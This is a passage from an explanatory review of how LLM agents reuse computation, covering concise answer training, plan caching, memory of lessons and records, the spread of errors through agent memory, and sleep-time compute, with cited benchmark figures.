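Direct answers also fail on harder problems. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave models records of trials in which two of up to 16 on-off variables determined the outcome, and asked which two. With 16 variables, there are 120 possible pairs. As the number of variables grew, models trained to reason at length stayed almost perfectly accurate, while a model told to give only its answer soon fell to chance or below.

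Training can make answers much shorter, however. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* compares two models that answer questions about images, each with about 4 billion parameters. One learned from concise, correct examples and writes about 30 tokens per answer, while the other, Qwen3.5-4B, writes 1,284. The paper estimates the computation as

operations per correct answer = 2 × parameters × tokens per answer / accuracy

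For Qwen3.5-4B this is 2 × 4 billion × 1,284 / 0.704, or about 14.6 trillion. The concise model needs 0.41 trillion, about 35 times less, and is nearly as accurate (0.691). These figures leave out the computation used to select the examples and train the model. The two models make different mistakes, so the concise model's reasoning is not just a shorter version of the other's.

The paper calls these short answers amortised inference only by analogy with the Bayesian method. Xue and colleagues also use "amortised" broadly, for any frequent computation where the learner does most of the work during learning.

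### A plan cache, step by step

An agent can also reuse reasoning without training by saving it as text. Saving final answers doesn't help much when the answer depends on outside data. For example, two people may ask for the key statistics of "this dataset" and mean different datasets, but the same plan would work for both. In *Agentic Plan Caching*, Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025) therefore store plans instead of answers.

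The agent has a planner, which decides what to find out, and an actor, a smaller model that looks it up in a document. Suppose the first question is what Costco's working capital ratio (current assets divided by current liabilities) was in 2019.

1. **Make a key.** A small model reduces the question to a short phrase describing its purpose, here "working capital ratio".
2. **Look it up.** The program searches the store for exactly the same phrase. The store is empty, so this is a miss.
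3. **Plan afresh after a miss.** A large model, GPT-4o, plans to ask for the two totals and divide them. The actor finds $23,485 million and $23,237 million, which gives 1.01.
4. **Extract a template.** A set of rules removes the lengthy reasoning from the record, and a small model removes names and numbers. The program saves the resulting general plan under the key.
5. **Adapt the template after a hit.** The next question asks for Best Buy's ratio in 2021 and produces the same key. A much cheaper model, Llama-3.1-8B, fills in the new company and year. The actor finds $12,540 million and $10,521 million, which gives 1.19.

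The key matters because comparing whole questions gives too much weight to details. Two unrelated questions about Costco may look more alike than these two questions about the same ratio. Zhang and colleagues say that the system makes a template only after a run with correct outputs, but their published algorithm doesn't check whether the outputs are correct.

They tested the cache on 200 questions about company finances:

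| Who plans | Total cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, every time | $4.03 | 91.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, every time | $0.21 | 54.0% |
| Llama with the full record of an earlier run after a hit, GPT-4o after a miss | $1.99 | 72.0% |
| Llama with a template after a hit, GPT-4o after a miss | $1.86 | 85.5% |

The cache had a hit rate of 46%. Templates worked much better than full records, which the small model had difficulty using. Zhang and colleagues report that, across all their tests, the cache cut costs by an average of 50% and kept 97% of the accuracy of planning from scratch.

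On the finance questions, wrong answers rose from 18 to 29, a larger loss than that last figure suggests. The cache saved $2.17 but led to 11 more errors, a saving of about 20 cents per additional error. If a wrong financial figure costs more than that, having GPT-4o plan every time is cheaper overall. The cache looks better on GAIA, a set of varied research tasks, where it reduced the cost from $69.02 to $16.27 and accuracy only from 37.6% to 37.0%.

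The cache also saved time, cutting the total for a test on 100 of the finance questions from 1,959 seconds to 1,425. Making a template took about 4 seconds, and each hit saved roughly 17 seconds of planning, so a single reuse saved more time than the template took to make. But many templates are never reused. The cache also starts empty, so only 14% of the first fifth of the questions were hits.

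### How often a stored plan applies

Hit rates depend mostly on how repetitive the work is. *AgenticCache* (2026) reports hit rates of at least 73% in one set of simulated household tasks, but only 39–46% in a cooking task that required more varied plans. In the cooking task and others in the same simulator, each miss delayed the agent by 9 to 29 seconds while it consulted a language model.

Building a cache can require calls to a language model. In one test in *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025), a cache answered 489 of an agent's 1,315 requests but took 100 calls to build, a net saving of 389 calls, or 30%. An agent may also repeat the same intermediate steps when its users ask different things. *SemanticALLI* (2026) stores such steps for a data-analysis system. After caching, only 21% of the calls in the part that produces charts needed a language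 model.

One way to get more hits is to accept keys that are similar but not identical. Zhang and colleagues tried this on the finance questions:

| Similarity required | Hit rate | Total cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 46% | $1.86 | 85.5% |
| Above 80% | 54% | $1.15 | 83.0% |
| Above 60% | 64% | $0.93 | 77.0% |

Looser matching also makes searching a large store slower. A search for similar keys took less than 0.1 milliseconds with 100 stored keys, but about 150 milliseconds with a million. An exact search took less than 0.06 milliseconds even with a million keys. Growing matching time was behind the utility problem in older planning programs, but it matters less here because the agent took about 14 seconds per question on average, so even the slowest search would add only about 1%. Larger stores do more harm by supplying unsuitable items than by slowing the search.

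In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), coding agents used memories from other kinds of programming task. They did better with the most similar memories than when a language model picked the best three of 20 retrieved memories or rewrote the retrieved memories to suit the new task. The paper's explanation is that it is hard to predict at the start of a long task what knowledge the agent will need.

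### Storing lessons

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that writes lessons, which are more general than plans, from both its successes and its failures. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. The agent then writes several lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice. When a new task arrives, the program finds the most similar past tasks and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions.

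Ouyang and colleagues tested this method on WebArena, a collection of tasks on realistic websites. The table compares its results with those of the same models without memory and of a system that stores routines from successful attempts.

| Model | Success without memory | With stored routines | With lessons | Steps per task, without memory and with lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 44.1% | 48.8% | 9.7 and 8.3 |
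| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% | 8.8 and 7.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 40.8% | 46.3% | 8.0 and 7.3 |

Lessons improved success for all three models, while stored routines made Claude slightly worse. The agents also took fewer steps on the websites, but that count leaves out the computation used to judge each attempt and write lessons, so total computation may not have fallen.

### Tasks that look alike, and facts that stop being true

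A stored plan can be worse than none if it belongs to a different task. *STRATA* (2026) describes an agent called Hermes in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science tasks. In one group of tasks, its memory supplied a detailed procedure for a goal that looked similar to the current one but was its opposite. Hermes followed the procedure exactly and scored −100 with one language model and −80 with another, while an agent without memory solved the task.

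*STRATA* links stored experiences that have opposing goals, so a search that returns a misleading experience also returns a warning and the experience that does fit. This raised the average ScienceWorld score from 78.7 to as much as 96.7. The search found the right warning in all three misleading test tasks, though the agent's success still depended on whether the language model followed the warning. General advice is safer than a detailed procedure because an agent can't carry it out blindly, but it also helps less when the new task matches the stored one.

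Most memory systems don't test whether a retrieved experience fits before using it, according to *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026). Such a test has to use information about the present situation, because the stored item may have been correct when the agent saved it. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives an example from a puzzle game in which the horizontal controls reverse between levels. In all three runs with the model Opus 5, the agent saved the direction that worked on level 4 and used it on level 5, where it was wrong.

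In two of the runs, the agent then rewrote its program to make the direction a setting it could change. On level 6 it tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions. In the third run, it replaced the old direction with the new one and failed again when the controls switched back. Making the direction a setting keeps the procedure but leaves the direction to be checked each time, much as a plan template leaves out the company and the year.

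Stored answers have the same weakness. If someone asks every morning how many alarms a pump raised in the past day, the answer changes even though the question doesn't. *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines* (2026) points out that a cache that matches only on the question cannot detect the change. Requiring a closer match wouldn't help, since the two questions are identical.

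### How stored errors spread

An agent that adds its own work to its memory can also copy its mistakes. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent tends to produce a very similar output. If the stored output was wrong, the new one is likely to be wrong too, and saving it adds another bad example to the memory.

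Researchers compared four policies for three agents. One agent writes code to answer questions about medical records, one predicts a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a computer network. Each agent began with 100 to 180 examples.

| What the agent adds to its memory | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
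| Work that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Work that matches the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The medical agent did worse with 2,411 records than with its original 100. Checking new records against the correct answer worked best for all three agents, but an agent in actual use rarely has that answer. The language model's approval was a much less reliable substitute, and the driving agent would have done better adding no records than relying on it.

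To confirm that errors in the records were responsible, Xiong and colleagues gave the driving agent the same retrieved examples with the correct paths filled in, and it immediately did better. The difference grew over time when the agent had saved everything or only what a language model approved, as expected if errors were building up.

Deleting records that had led to poor results helped when the judge was reliable. Deleting both these records and those the agent rarely retrieved raised the medical agent's accuracy from 38.9% to 42.9% and left only 248 records. With a language model as the judge, the same policy reduced the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.8%. When the judge is poor, the agent both adds bad records and deletes good ones.

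Deleting a wrong lesson may also come too late to prevent the mistake from returning. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe this problem, which they call error reproduction. The agent follows the wrong lesson and saves a record of what it did. It can later draw a new lesson from that record and repeat the mistake, even if someone has deleted the original lesson.

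Their remedy is to save records of actions and results, write a lesson from them only when a task calls for one, and throw the lesson away afterwards. They tested several kinds of memory with three language models on household tasks, online shopping and ScienceWorld. These are the average success rates over all nine combinations:

| What the agent keeps | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
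| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Records | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary lessons | 59.9% |

The last method also needed the fewest language model calls on average, partly because it sometimes used the records directly and partly because the agent finished some tasks in fewer steps. It has other advantages besides discarding lessons, such as learning which kind of advice suits which task. To isolate the effect of discarding lessons, Wang and colleagues also tested a version that differed only in keeping them. With Llama-4-Scout, keeping the lessons lowered success on household tasks from 54.7% to 26.7%, below the 29.3% for an agent with no memory. With a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, success fell only from 96.0% to 92.7%.

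This is good evidence that keeping lessons can do harm, but less direct evidence about why. Wang and colleagues found that flawed lessons tended to follow earlier flawed lessons, which fits error reproduction but doesn't prove that the earlier ones caused the later ones. Ouyang and colleagues got the opposite ranking, with agents that stored lessons doing better than agents that stored records on all three models they tested. The studies used different tasks, models and methods of writing lessons, so whether lessons are worth keeping probably depends on how good they are.

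Lessons can also deteriorate as an agent revises them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) explains that each round of summarising tends to remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. Advice for moving an object then seems to apply to a task where the agent must clean the object first. Over 15 ScienceWorld tasks, an agent that kept merging its lessons into one store finished 203 points behind one that used only lessons from the current task. The merged store accumulated overgeneralised lessons about five times as fast.

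### Reasoning before the question arrives

In the third approach, the model reasons when it would otherwise be idle. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, give a model a text without a question and ask it to work out and write down whatever might be useful. When a question arrives, the model reads its notes and can answer with much less reasoning.

One test problem describes a game in which Alice and Bob take turns removing 1 or 4 tokens from a stack. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last token wins. Before seeing the question, a model could work out that Bob can force a win whenever the number of tokens leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5. The question is how many such numbers there are up to 2,024. The model then only has to count 404 with remainder 0 and 405 with remainder 2, for a total of 809. The same result would also show who wins with 1,000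 tokens, but it wouldn't help with a game in which players remove 1 or 3.

On school and competition mathematics problems, the notes let models reach the same accuracy with about a fifth as many tokens after the question arrived. Writing the notes also takes tokens, so the total saving depends on how many questions share the notes. When Lin and colleagues divided those tokens among ten questions per text, the average compute per question was up to 2.5 times lower than with one question.

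This figure assumes that a token written while the user waits costs ten times as much as one written beforehand. To illustrate the effect of this assumption with invented numbers, suppose fresh reasoning takes 1,000 tokens per question, writing the notes takes 10,000, and an answer based on them takes 200.

| Cost per question | Fresh reasoning | Notes for 1 question | Notes for 10 questions | Notes for 20 questions |
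|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens cost 10 times as much while the user waits | 10,000 | 12,000 | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| All tokens cost the same | 1,000 | 10,200 | 1,200 | 700 |

If waiting is expensive, the notes pay for themselves with the second question. If it isn't, they take 13 questions.

The notes also help more when the questions are easier to predict. Lin and colleagues sorted the school problems into five groups by the probability that a separate language model assigned to each question given the text, and the notes gave a larger advantage on the more predictable questions.

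Lin and colleagues used a more demanding comparison than the other studies, letting the model without notes reason for longer and longer. With plenty of reasoning, that model slightly outperformed the one with notes on the school problems, perhaps because the notes contained distracting material. On the competition problems, most models gained clearly from the notes, but o1, a model trained to reason at length, gained little. Zhang and colleagues also compared their plan cache with a strong planner that started afresh each time, and the cache was cheaper but less accurate in every test. In their main comparisons, Ouyang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues did not give the agents without memory extra reasoning to match the computation that the other agents used on lessons. Letting an agent reason for longer might therefore produce some of the same gain.

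Lin and colleagues also tried their method on programming. They let an agent explore a software project before it learned which feature to add. When the agent had little time to reason afterwards, this preparation reduced the tokens it needed by up to about a third. With more time, the agent without preparation did better. The score measured only whether the agent edited the same files as the human programmers, and the prepared agent tended to edit too many files.
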